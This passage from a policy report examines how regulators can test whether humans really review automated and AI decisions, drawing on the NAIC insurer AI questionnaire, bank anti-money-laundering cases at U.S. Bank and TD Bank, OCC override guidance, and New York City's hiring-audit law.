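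The fifth draft appears in the meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) and has four parts. In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in each area of business, including claims and decisions about medical care. Exhibit B covers governance. Exhibit C covers high-risk models, including who built them and when they were last tested. Exhibit D covers the data behind the models, in 25 categories that range from weather to facial recognition. Most of this would help with auditing a model or checking that the insurer has written policies.

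Item 2b of Exhibit B, which covers AI systems with a direct impact on consumers, is the main exception. Since the fifth draft, it has prompted insurers to say whether there is "a human in the loop", whether the system handles high volumes, how errors are found and resolved, and whether the company reduced staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is unusually direct for an AI questionnaire. An insurer that reported high volumes and large staff cuts would be an obvious candidate for closer examination.

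However, none of the exhibits covers override rates, minutes per case, or reviewers' targets and pay. An insurer that ran its claims department like the rushed office in the first section could answer item 2b truthfully without revealing much.

| Prompt in item 2b | A truthful answer from the rushed office | A more useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Is a human in the loop? | Yes, a reviewer approves every decision | What share of seeded errors do reviewers catch? |
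| Are volumes high? | Yes | How many cases does each reviewer handle in a day, and how long do the logs show for each? |
| How does the company find and resolve errors? | Reviewers can overrule the AI, and customers can appeal | Does anyone re-review a random sample of accepted recommendations? |
| Did the company reduce staff? | No | What was the caseload per reviewer before and after the system arrived? |

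The question about staff cuts would miss companies whose workload grew faster than their workforce. At the software company in the second section, the load per reviewer doubled even though the number of reviewers rose by half. The question would also miss naviHealth's target for keeping nursing-home stays close to a prediction, because a company can introduce such a target without cutting staff.

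Some insurers might not have to answer item 2b. Regulators can choose between a narrative version of Exhibit B and a checklist, and the prompts appear only in the narrative version. The checklist covers staff training and consumer complaints, but not human review, volumes or staff cuts.

The draft's definitions create another gap. A system that suggests an answer to an employee counts as "augmentation", while one that provides information without suggesting a decision counts as "support". The draft treats only systems that augment or automate decisions as having a direct consumer impact. An insurer that described its tool as a guide, as UnitedHealth does with nH Predict, could classify it as support and omit it from its answer, even if it disciplined staff for departing from the tool's predictions. Regulators could close this gap by classifying a system according to how managers use its output,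 because a company that judges staff by how closely they follow a figure is treating that figure as a recommendation.

The NAIC intends the questionnaire to supplement its handbooks, and the answers should influence how thoroughly regulators examine an insurer. States can also add questions. Item 2b may therefore be an adequate first screen if examiners follow up reports of high volumes by asking for rosters, targets and logs. But states will keep the answers confidential, so researchers and customers won't be able to check whether examiners ask for those records.

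### "A human is in the loop"

AM Best rates the financial strength of insurers. Edin Imsirovic spoke for the agency at the NAIC working group's meeting on 13 August 2026. He said that when he asks about governance, insurers most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Most tell him this in conversation, and he has not seen much documentation. These are his own impressions, because AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information. If they are right, nearly every insurer will answer the first prompt in item 2b the same way, and examiners will learn almost nothing from it.

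Imsirovic suggested that a better test for AI that prepares claim summaries or extracts medical information for staff is whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result instead of accepting it. The same conditions distinguish harmful reliance from an error that any reviewer might have missed. An examiner could check the reviewer's information by looking at the documents the software displays, time by looking at the caseload, and authority by reading the override policy.

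He also said that an insurer should be able to show an example of someone challenging or changing the AI's result, or stopping the process. That would expose an insurer whose staff never intervene, but the requirement is easy to meet. Each reviewer in the rushed office could supply two examples a day, even though they override only ten recommendations per 1,000. The examiner should choose the cases instead, and include recommendations that the reviewer accepted.

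Asked where companies struggle most, Imsirovic said that too many add AI tools without redesigning how people work. In his account, a trial usually goes well, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that the process around it has not kept up. Two insurers with the same tool and similar controls can end up with very different levels of risk. He was discussing governance in general and presented no data on reviewers' decisions, but his point supports auditing deployers for much the same reason as the example of the two benefit offices with identical models.

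### Insurers' objections

Insurers opposed parts of the pilot before it started. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* quotes a letter of 5 December 2025 from trade groups for life, health, property and other insurers. They complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no fixed duration, and that regulators could apparently penalise companies for what they found. *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises insurers to treat a request as effectively an early examination.

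The complaint about penalties is partly right. A company that expects punishment for an honest answer will probably have its lawyers write a vague one, so regulators would learn less from the pilot. But a promise never to act on the answers would leave customers unprotected if an insurer admitted to something serious. Regulators could instead promise leniency for problems that an insurer discloses and corrects.

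The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, raised more detailed objections in July 2026. It asked the NAIC to separate questions for market-conduct examinations from those for financial ones, and to let companies send the same answers to several states. It also asked the NAIC to drop Exhibit D, which it considered burdensome and of limited value. That last objection is fair if the goal is to detect harmful reliance. An insurer could probably produce its caseloads and reviewers' targets with less effort than a list of data sources for every model, and an examiner would learn more from the caseloads and targets about how people use the output. Exhibit D may still be useful for finding unfair discrimination.

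ACLI's proposal to leave out simple, transparent models is less convincing. ACLI argued that regulators already understand these models, and cited an analysis by the European insurance regulator which found that the risks come mainly from governance and business practices, not the type of model. But that finding is a reason to examine business practices whatever model the insurer uses, as with Cigna's PxDx. The fifth draft still covers generalised linear models, a common family of transparent models, but counts them separately so that regulators can decide whether to ask more.

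ACLI commented on the fourth draft, before the NAIC added the prompts on human review and staff cuts, so its letter does not show whether life insurers would object to those prompts.

The working group planned two more rounds of public comment and hoped to adopt a final version at the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), scheduled for 14 to 17 November in Dallas. It is unclear whether the meeting adopted the supplement or whether item 2b survived the revisions. States can go further on their own. In November California asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). In early December Connecticut proposed that insurers keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to stop it from taking unauthorised actions, according to Rodriguez's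 *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026). Such tests may miss harmful reliance if they leave out the employees who review the output.

### Laws that require a clinician's own judgement

Some states have stricter rules for utilisation review, in which a health insurer decides whether treatment is medically necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. A physician or another qualified clinician must make that decision and consider the patient's history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to use independent medical judgement before refusing care as medically unnecessary, and not to rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

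These laws are hard to enforce because they require the clinician to think about the individual patient, not just take part in the decision. A signature in the file shows that a doctor took part, but Cigna's doctors also signed the refusals they allegedly issued at about one a second. To test whether a doctor used independent judgement, an examiner would need the doctor's review logs and, if those looked plausible, a blind re-review of some refusals.

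The examiner would also have to look at staff who cannot refuse requests themselves, such as the coordinators who refer cases to UnitedHealth's medical directors. If the medical directors use their own judgement, a company organised this way might comply with laws like California's or Arizona's while a target still influenced which patients risked refusal. State examiners could rarely test this for Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans. For other health insurance, they could ask for the criteria used to appraise everyone who handles a request before it reaches the clinician.

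## What does bank supervision show about examining incentives, staffing and overrides?

Bank supervisors have looked more closely at working conditions than California's insurance examiners did at State Farm. US supervisors have penalised banks partly for employing too few investigators, and British supervisors have reviewed the bonuses of sales staff. US supervisors also advised lenders for nearly thirty years to track how often employees overruled a credit score, but withdrew that advice in April 2026. Most of the software in these cases was simpler than current AI, but supervisors still had to ask whether people had the time and incentive to correct it.

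### Examiners who come back

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. Federal law lets its examiners examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, so they can ask for rosters, bonus plans and internal memos as well as model documentation. When they find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank correct it. If the bank doesn't, the OCC can issue a public order and impose a fine.

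The OCC examines banks regularly and assigns examiners to the large ones, whereas a one-off auditor sees a deployer only once. The OCC's examiners can compare this year's staffing plan with last year's. Suppose alerts rise by half over two years while the number of investigators stays the same. Each year's figures might look tolerable alone, but an examiner who saw both would worry about the trend. Returning examiners can also check whether a bank has kept its promises. The drawback is that they can keep giving the bank more time, as they did at Wells Fargo.

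### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. Software scans a bank's transactions and raises an alert when something looks unusual. An investigator then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the country, limited its alerts about suspicious activity to the number its investigators could handle. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set its software to produce a certain number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. The software ran 22 searches for suspicious patterns, and the bank capped the six that produced the most alerts. The bank also blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious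 the later activity looked. A 2013 review of three searches found that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

The caps let the bank employ fewer people. For much of this period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012 it had 30 for more than $340 billion in assets. In December 2009 the head of its anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He expected alerts to rise by 47% and inquiries from law enforcement by 123%. Another employee noted that the number of alerts worked depended increasingly on staffing alone, and called this "a risk item". The bank also paid investigators less than its competitors did, and some left for those competitors.

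More careful investigators would not have solved the problem, because they never saw the suppressed transactions. The bank in effect treated a missing alert as a decision that nothing was wrong. An auditor who timed the investigators and re-reviewed their decisions might have found excellent work on every alert that reached them.

### Testing below the threshold

From 2007 the bank checked for suspicious activity its alerts were missing by investigating a sample of transactions just below the alert limits as if they had produced alerts. In November 2011 staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) says the tests regularly found that more than 25% of the transactions, and as many as 80%, should have led to one.

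Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank did so because the tests showed it was failing to deal with a continuing problem.

An invented example shows how such a test can reveal a problem that doesn't appear in ordinary records. Suppose software ranks 1,000 unusual transactions by risk, and the bank caps alerts at 200 because it has only enough investigators for that many. They have a reasonable caseload, finish every alert on time and file reports on half of them. They then read 40 of the 100 transactions ranked just below the cap. If two are suspicious, the cap may be in about the right place. If 20 are suspicious, the bank is probably missing about 50 in that band alone. Transactions just below the cap would then be as likely to be suspicious as the average one above it, which suggests that the bank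 set the cap according to how many staff it had.

The result applies only to the band that the investigators sampled. Transactions far below the line are usually less suspicious, so the result doesn't show that half of everything U.S. Bank ignored was worth reporting. When the bank later reviewed several six-month periods, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, equal to about 9% of the alerts. Those reviews also covered other failures, such as money transfers by people who weren't customers, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the investigators' result. The late reports covered more than $700 million in transactions, and FinCEN expected that reviewing the rest of the period would have produced many more reports.

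The original tests were also weak because the staff who ran them wanted more resources and judged for themselves what was suspicious. But in about 2014 an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 28% and 50%, so 68 files were enough to rule out the defence that there was little to find below the limits.

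The same test would work wherever software decides which cases a person sees. If a lender's AI approves cases above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to staff, an auditor can re-review a sample of cases just above the threshold. Unlike seeded cases, these contain real errors. The auditor should also ask how the deployer chose the threshold and whether it moved when the number of staff changed.

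### What the supervisor missed, and what the bank paid

An OCC examiner assigned to U.S. Bank repeatedly warned officials not to fit monitoring to the size of the staff. The examiner had the right concern but apparently didn't know about the bank's alert caps, because the bank concealed them. One employee left references to limited resources out of a meeting's minutes for fear of the OCC's reaction. Compliance staff generally disclosed problems only in response to specific requests. In a draft of a 2013 presentation for the chief executive, employees listed the alert caps among the bank's vulnerabilities, but the chief compliance officer removed them.

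Examiners therefore need to ask narrow questions. A bank can easily answer "Do you have enough staff?" with reassurance, but it would struggle to answer "What determines the number of alerts each month?" without mentioning a cap or lying. Examiners could also have asked why a test had ended after five years and requested its last results.

The OCC did follow up on one related matter, the validation of the bank's monitoring software. In 2008 it found that the bank had not validated the software properly. In 2010 it found that the person who had since validated it was also responsible for running it, and recommended an independent validation. The bank then had the software's manager write the validation and a colleague sign it. The manager told the colleague that a regulator could eventually force the bank to pay for a proper review, but "[u]ntil we are forced to go there", the colleague's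 signature was enough. A returning examiner could catch this by asking the colleague what they had tested.

In February 2018 the parent company admitted its conduct and agreed to a $528 million penalty, and in exchange prosecutors deferred criminal charges for two years. The penalty included $75 million for the OCC. FinCEN assessed $185 million but counted all but $70 million as paid through the settlement with prosecutors, and the Federal Reserve added $15 million, bringing the total to $613 million. Paul, Weiss (2018), a law firm, explains how the agencies credited these payments against one another. In March 2020 FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

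Doubling a team of 30 investigators for five years would have cost about $22.5 million, assuming $150,000 a year for each. The penalties were far larger than the likely savings, though they also covered other violations, including inaccurate reports of cash transactions. A bank may still risk imposing a cap if it thinks supervisors are unlikely to discover it. Unlike these penalties, the maximum fine in the State Farm case could be less than the cost of adequate staffing.

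### TD Bank's flat budget

Six years later, TD Bank pleaded guilty to similar failures. According to the Justice Department's announcement, reproduced in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which required that the budget not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

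FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds details about incentives and staffing, although the bank admits only the facts in its plea agreements. In some years, the two executives responsible for preventing money laundering listed developing the programme within the flat budget as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments. The people who could have asked for more investigators had a reason not to, so suspicious customers could go uninvestigated without anyone telling investigators to ignore them. An auditor who read only the investigators' targets would have missed this incentive.

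Unlike U.S. Bank, TD Bank had a visible backlog. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting, and internal reports had shown the investigation teams in "red" status since 2016. A senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019. The global head of the programme replied with a plan that included looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor" and cut the time analysts spent on each case. The backlog had cleared by 2020, partly because the bank hired more staff, but a shrinking backlog is poor evidence of better review if managers are also cutting the time for each case.

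TD Bank also kept alerts down by leaving gaps in what the software looked for. When staff proposed updating the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. Staff could therefore take countries off the list but not add any. In 2020 the bank dropped a plan to add Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to some searches for terrorist financing because doing so would have produced too many alerts.

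One search that did cover Zelle raised an alert when an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. Zelle's own limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected only a handful of alerts a month from such searches, but still cited the searches to a regulator as monitoring, without describing the thresholds. An auditor can expose an arrangement like this by asking how many alerts each search produced last year and what a customer would have to do to trigger one.

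ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports a combined settlement of $3.1 billion with the four agencies. The OCC (2024) also restricted the bank's growth, and its examiner-in-charge will monitor the bank's compliance with the order, according to an article on Mondaq. However, continuing supervision had not prevented the problem. Over the previous decade, regulators and the bank's internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring programme, which hardly changed between 2014 and 2022.

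Both cases are strong evidence that a budget can determine what people get to review. They are weaker evidence of how well investigators judged the alerts they received, which was not the main subject of either investigation.

### Britain's review of sales bonuses

Supervisors can also act on incentives before they know how many customers have been harmed. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, examined how 22 banks, insurers and investment firms paid their sales staff between September 2010 and September 2011. It was concerned about mis-selling, which includes recommending unsuitable products and giving customers misleading information. The FSA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2012) reported that 20 of the 22 had bonus schemes with features that made mis-selling more likely, and that the risk was significant in six. Eleven of the 20 were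 not managing the risk properly.

One firm multiplied bonuses by up to eight for staff who sold enough insurance-type products alongside other products, and backdated the increase to the start of the month. The FSA called this a retrospective accelerator and thought it very unlikely that any firm could control the risk. Suppose a salesperson earns £10 a sale, rising to £20 for every sale that month once they reach 50. With 49 sales they earn £490, and with 50 they earn £1,000. The fiftieth sale therefore earns them £510, 51 times the usual £10, whether or not the customer needs the product.

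A target for agreeing with an AI could have the same effect. If a reviewer handles 1,000 cases a month and gets a $300 bonus for agreeing with the AI in at least 97% of them, the reviewer loses the bonus on the thirty-first override. An auditor who knew this could check whether many reviewers stopped at or just below 30 overrides, and whether they overrode less towards the end of the month. The FSA saw a comparable pattern at a firm that cut salaries when sales fell. Several advisers close to a pay cut made many sales at the end of the quarter, some of them to relatives, and one rushed through six in the last few days. A pattern in the overrides would not by itself show that reviewers had accepted wrong recommendations, so the auditor should re-review acceptances from early and late in the month and compare the error rates.

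The FSA also criticised most firms for relying on routine checks of their staff instead of looking harder at the riskiest people, such as those with very high sales. Some managers earned bonuses on the sales of staff whose work they were supposed to check. A supervisor who approves overrides has a similar conflict if their bonus depends on how many cases the team closes.

The review found that risky schemes were common among these firms, but not how many customers had bought the wrong product. The FSA acted without waiting for that evidence. All 11 firms with poor controls agreed to improve them, and the regulator referred one firm to its enforcement division. Some firms also checked samples of past sales for systematic mis-selling. Acting on risky incentives before measuring the harm seems sensible for a deployer audit too, since changing a dangerous bonus takes little effort and measuring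 the harm can take months. The FSA warned firms not to replace bonuses with sales targets or appraisals that had the same effect, and noted that similar risks could arise in claims processing and complaints handling.

### Wells Fargo's supervisors knew about the complaints

Bank supervisors had similar evidence about incentives at Wells Fargo but did much less with it. The bank encouraged employees to sell eight products to each household, in a programme called "Going for Gr-Eight". In September 2016 it paid a $185 million fine for sales practices that had led employees to open as many as two million fake accounts.

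In January 2010, OCC examiners met a senior Wells Fargo executive and asked about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming the incentive plans, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*. The fine came six years and eight months later. The bank's audit committee had received reports of the problem as early as 2005, according to DS News.

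The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) faults the agency's own examiners for concentrating on the bank's processes and paying too little attention to what those processes were reporting. The examiners also reached conclusions without testing anything or finding out what had caused the complaints. Consumerist's *Bank Regulator Knew Of Problems At Wells Fargo In 2010, Did Nothing* (2017) quotes the review as finding no evidence that examiners tested the bank's controls over sales practices in depth, at least from 2011 through 2014.

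In 2010 the OCC issued a matter requiring attention, telling Wells Fargo to set up a company-wide system for handling complaints. American Banker reports that the agency moved the deadline to 2011 and then 2012, and closed the matter in 2013 even though the bank had not fully corrected the problem.

The examiners already knew about the sales goal and the complaints, and they had the legal power to demand more information. They could have drawn a random sample of new accounts and asked the customers whether they had wanted them. They might have learned more from a few hundred calls than from several years of reading about complaint procedures. Supervisors who find a worrying target should set a date for testing its effects, because otherwise they can go on discussing the bank's controls indefinitely.

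### Counting overrides in both directions

Lenders often give each applicant a credit score and approve those above a cut-off. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin with an appendix for examiners, describes how a bank should monitor employees who override the score. An override is high-side if the employee refuses someone who scored above the cut-off, and low-side if the employee approves someone who scored below it. The OCC recommended dividing the number of each type by the number of applicants on that side of the cut-off.

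Suppose 7,000 applicants score above the cut-off and 3,000 score below it each year. In the first year, staff refuse 350 of the higher group and approve 240 of the lower, so the high-side override rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 8%. In the second year, they refuse 560 and approve 30, so the rates are 8% and 1%. Staff have become much harsher, but a single override rate would not show this, because both years have 590 overrides, or 5.9% of applicants.

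The two kinds of override also leave different evidence. A low-side override results in a loan, so the bank eventually learns whether the customer repaid it. If 6% of borrowers just above the cut-off default and only 5% of low-side overrides do, staff are probably choosing well. But a high-side override produces no loan, so the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The same is true of every low scorer whom staff refused in line with the score. Repayment records can therefore reveal wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, and an auditor concerned about applicants would need to re-review a sample of refusals.

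The OCC also wanted banks to sort overrides by whether they were based on bank policy, information the model lacks (such as large deposits at the bank), or "gut feeling". Management was to measure how each kind performed and phase out those that didn't prove effective. Sorting overrides is more useful than only counting them, because informed overrides may improve decisions while intuitive ones may make them worse.

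Some banks sent applicants with scores in a band around the cut-off, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off. Otherwise, a bank could lower its reported override rate by widening the band. Examiners also compared overrides between groups protected by fair-lending law and other applicants, to see whether staff made exceptions more readily for some people than for others with similar scores.

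The OCC's main worry was that staff would override too much. It told banks to set maximum override rates and warned that excessive overrides would defeat the purpose of having a model. It set no minimum and did not ask whether staff were accepting wrong scores. A maximum could also discourage good overrides if it became a target (Goodhart's law). But if a bank used both a model and human judgement, the OCC expected it to confirm regularly that both were valid, and an examiner looking for harmful reliance on the model could have cited this expectation. The FDIC (2024), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, still told examiners in its examination manual to expect management to review how overrides performed.

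### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, test and use models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, rescinded the agency's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including its appendix on overrides.

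| Subject | Earlier guidance | Guidance since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Track them by reason and measure how they perform (1997). Treat a high rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, as a sign that the model may need revision (2011) | The passage on monitoring covers changes in products, customers and markets but not overrides |
| Human judgement | Confirm that both the model and the human judgement are valid (1997) | Use outcomes to check expert judgement built into a model's design. Users benefit from knowing a model's limits and adding other analysis |
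| Challenge to the model | Depends on incentives, competence and influence, with support from pay and corporate culture (2011) | Depends on expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |

For a deployer audit, the change to "effective challenge" matters less than the loss of the advice on overrides, which dealt directly with what employees do with a model's output. In both versions of the guidance, effective challenge means that specialists critically examine the model. A bank could do that well while its loan officers approved every recommendation unread. The new guidance also still mentions conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between the people who build a model and those who validate it.

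SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should apply their general risk management to these tools. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from managing models badly.

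The agencies say they drew on fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and wanted banks to match their efforts to the risk. This has some merit, because a small bank that buys a standard credit score should not need the same controls as a bank with hundreds of its own models. The statement about criticism also rests on existing regulations about the role of guidance, so it changes less than it seems to. The cases against U.S. Bank and TD Bank relied on the Bank Secrecy Act, which still requires banks to give the person in charge of compliance enough authority and resources, so examiners can still penalise a bank for capping its alerts.

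Examiners have less to rely on when they ask about overrides, because the advice to track them came mainly from guidance. A bank that stops sorting overrides by reason may break no law, and its examiner will have fewer records to request. The exclusion of generative AI is also hard to defend where employees approve its output. A loan officer who signs a credit assessment drafted by a language model may miss its errors for the same reasons as any other hurried reviewer, and the technology's newness makes little difference to the applicant. The agencies could have postponed the technical advice on validation and still asked banks to record how often staff change what the AI has written, and why.

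The agencies may still do so. In April the OCC announced that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. They could usefully ask each bank how many AI outputs an employee approves in a day, what happens to employees who reject outputs, and who decided how many cases each employee would see.

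## What did New York City's hiring-audit law achieve by auditing the tool?

Bank examiners can ask how many alerts each investigator handles and what managers earn bonuses for. New York City took a narrower approach to software that screens job applicants. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to have an outside auditor check certain hiring tools for bias every year and to publish the results. The law's first three years are a useful test of how much a regulator can learn by auditing the tool and leaving employers to judge how their recruiters use it.

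### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. It applies to hiring, including early screening, and to promotion, for jobs tied to an office in the city. An employer that only searches a database of CVs and invites people to apply doesn't need an audit, because those people aren't yet candidates.

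The city's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), explains the main duties. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. It doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

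Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500. But Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so nobody can be sure what the total penalty would be.

### How the impact ratio works

The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

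Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an invented example in which a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

An impact ratio also doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. A tool that scored a large number of applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 but would be useless for choosing staff. The auditor doesn't have to estimate the tool's error rate (*e* in the first section) or how many errors recruiters catch.

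When a tool produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants. Suppose a museum and a supermarket chain use the same tool, and each receives 320 applications, half from men and half from women. At both employers, 100 men and 60 women score above the median, so the scoring rates are 62.5% and 37.5%, and both publish a ratio of 0.6. The museum's recruiters read every application, although the score counts for more than any other factor in their decisions. The supermarket chain's recruiters read only the top-scoring tenth and reject everyone else.

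| | Museum | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Published impact ratio for women | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Applications that a recruiter reads | 320 | 32 |
| Men whose applications a recruiter reads | 160 | 28 |
| Women whose applications a recruiter reads | 160 | 4 |

The supermarket chain rejects 156 of the 160 women without anyone reading their applications. At its real cut-off, the women's ratio is 4 divided by 28, or about 0.14. If the top tenth had instead contained 16 men and 16 women, the ratio would have been 1, but the published figure would still have been 0.6.

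Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the median because employers set their own cut-offs. They recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores. That would make the supermarket chain's figure less misleading, but it wouldn't show whether the museum's recruiters spend five minutes or five seconds on each application.

Tools that select applicants outright create a different ambiguity. The rules let the auditor count everyone who moved forward in the hiring process, without determining whether the tool or the recruiters caused a disparity. A ratio of 0.6 could mean that the tool favoured men and the recruiters accepted all its recommendations, or that the tool treated men and women equally and the recruiters turned down more women.

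### Who decides whether the law applies?

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

Coverage therefore depends on how much recruiters rely on the tool, and the employer judges this itself. Suppose a company gives a tool's score 34% of the weight in its decisions, and gives experience and a written test 33% each. The law covers the tool. If the company lowers the score's weight to 32% and raises the other two to 34% each, the law no longer covers it, although most applicants would get the same result.

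Recruiters may also not follow the weights in a policy. The British regulator found managers who were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants. For those applicants, the score is the only criterion, whatever the policy says about experience. An employer could honestly but wrongly believe that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. An auditor could test this by comparing the scores with a log of which applications recruiters opened, but the bias audit does not include this check.

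Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They acknowledge that the current test might encourage employers to rely less on these tools. But it can't do so reliably unless somebody checks, and without checks it mostly encourages employers to describe their reliance as modest. Their proposal seems better, even though some careful employers would have to pay for an audit they can now avoid. An auditor could then measure how recruiters use the tool, whereas now an employer can cite its own account of that use to skip the audit.

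### Searching 391 employers for audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents the law requires. The students searched the websites of randomly assigned employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed.

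Of 391 employers, 18 had published a bias audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both. Even among the 267 with jobs open in the city at the time, the students found only 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that theirs was exempt. Others may have been unaware of the law, been waiting for an auditor, paid for an audit and kept it private, or hidden their audit deep in the website. Employers can also send the notice by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

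Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but checking would require knowing how recruiters at each company use the scores, and neither the students nor the bias auditors had the power to find that out.

### What the auditors saw

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose favourable data. Cen and Alur (2024) also note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors or standard-setting bodies decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

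Some of the auditors interviewed said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors were few, were relying on memory, and would benefit from more auditing, but the published figures are consistent with their accounts. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. An employer with a bad result may well prefer risking a city fine to publishing evidence that could be used to sue it for discrimination.

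Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier finding partly because each audit contains many ratios. They also found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the ratios a great deal. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and the auditor leaves out 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Using extreme assumptions like these, the researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

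Some audits had little connection to any employer's recruiting. An employer can use data pooled from several companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. At least one auditor, working with test data, assigned random scores to made-up applicants.

### The state tests the city's reviewers

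In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit's methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.

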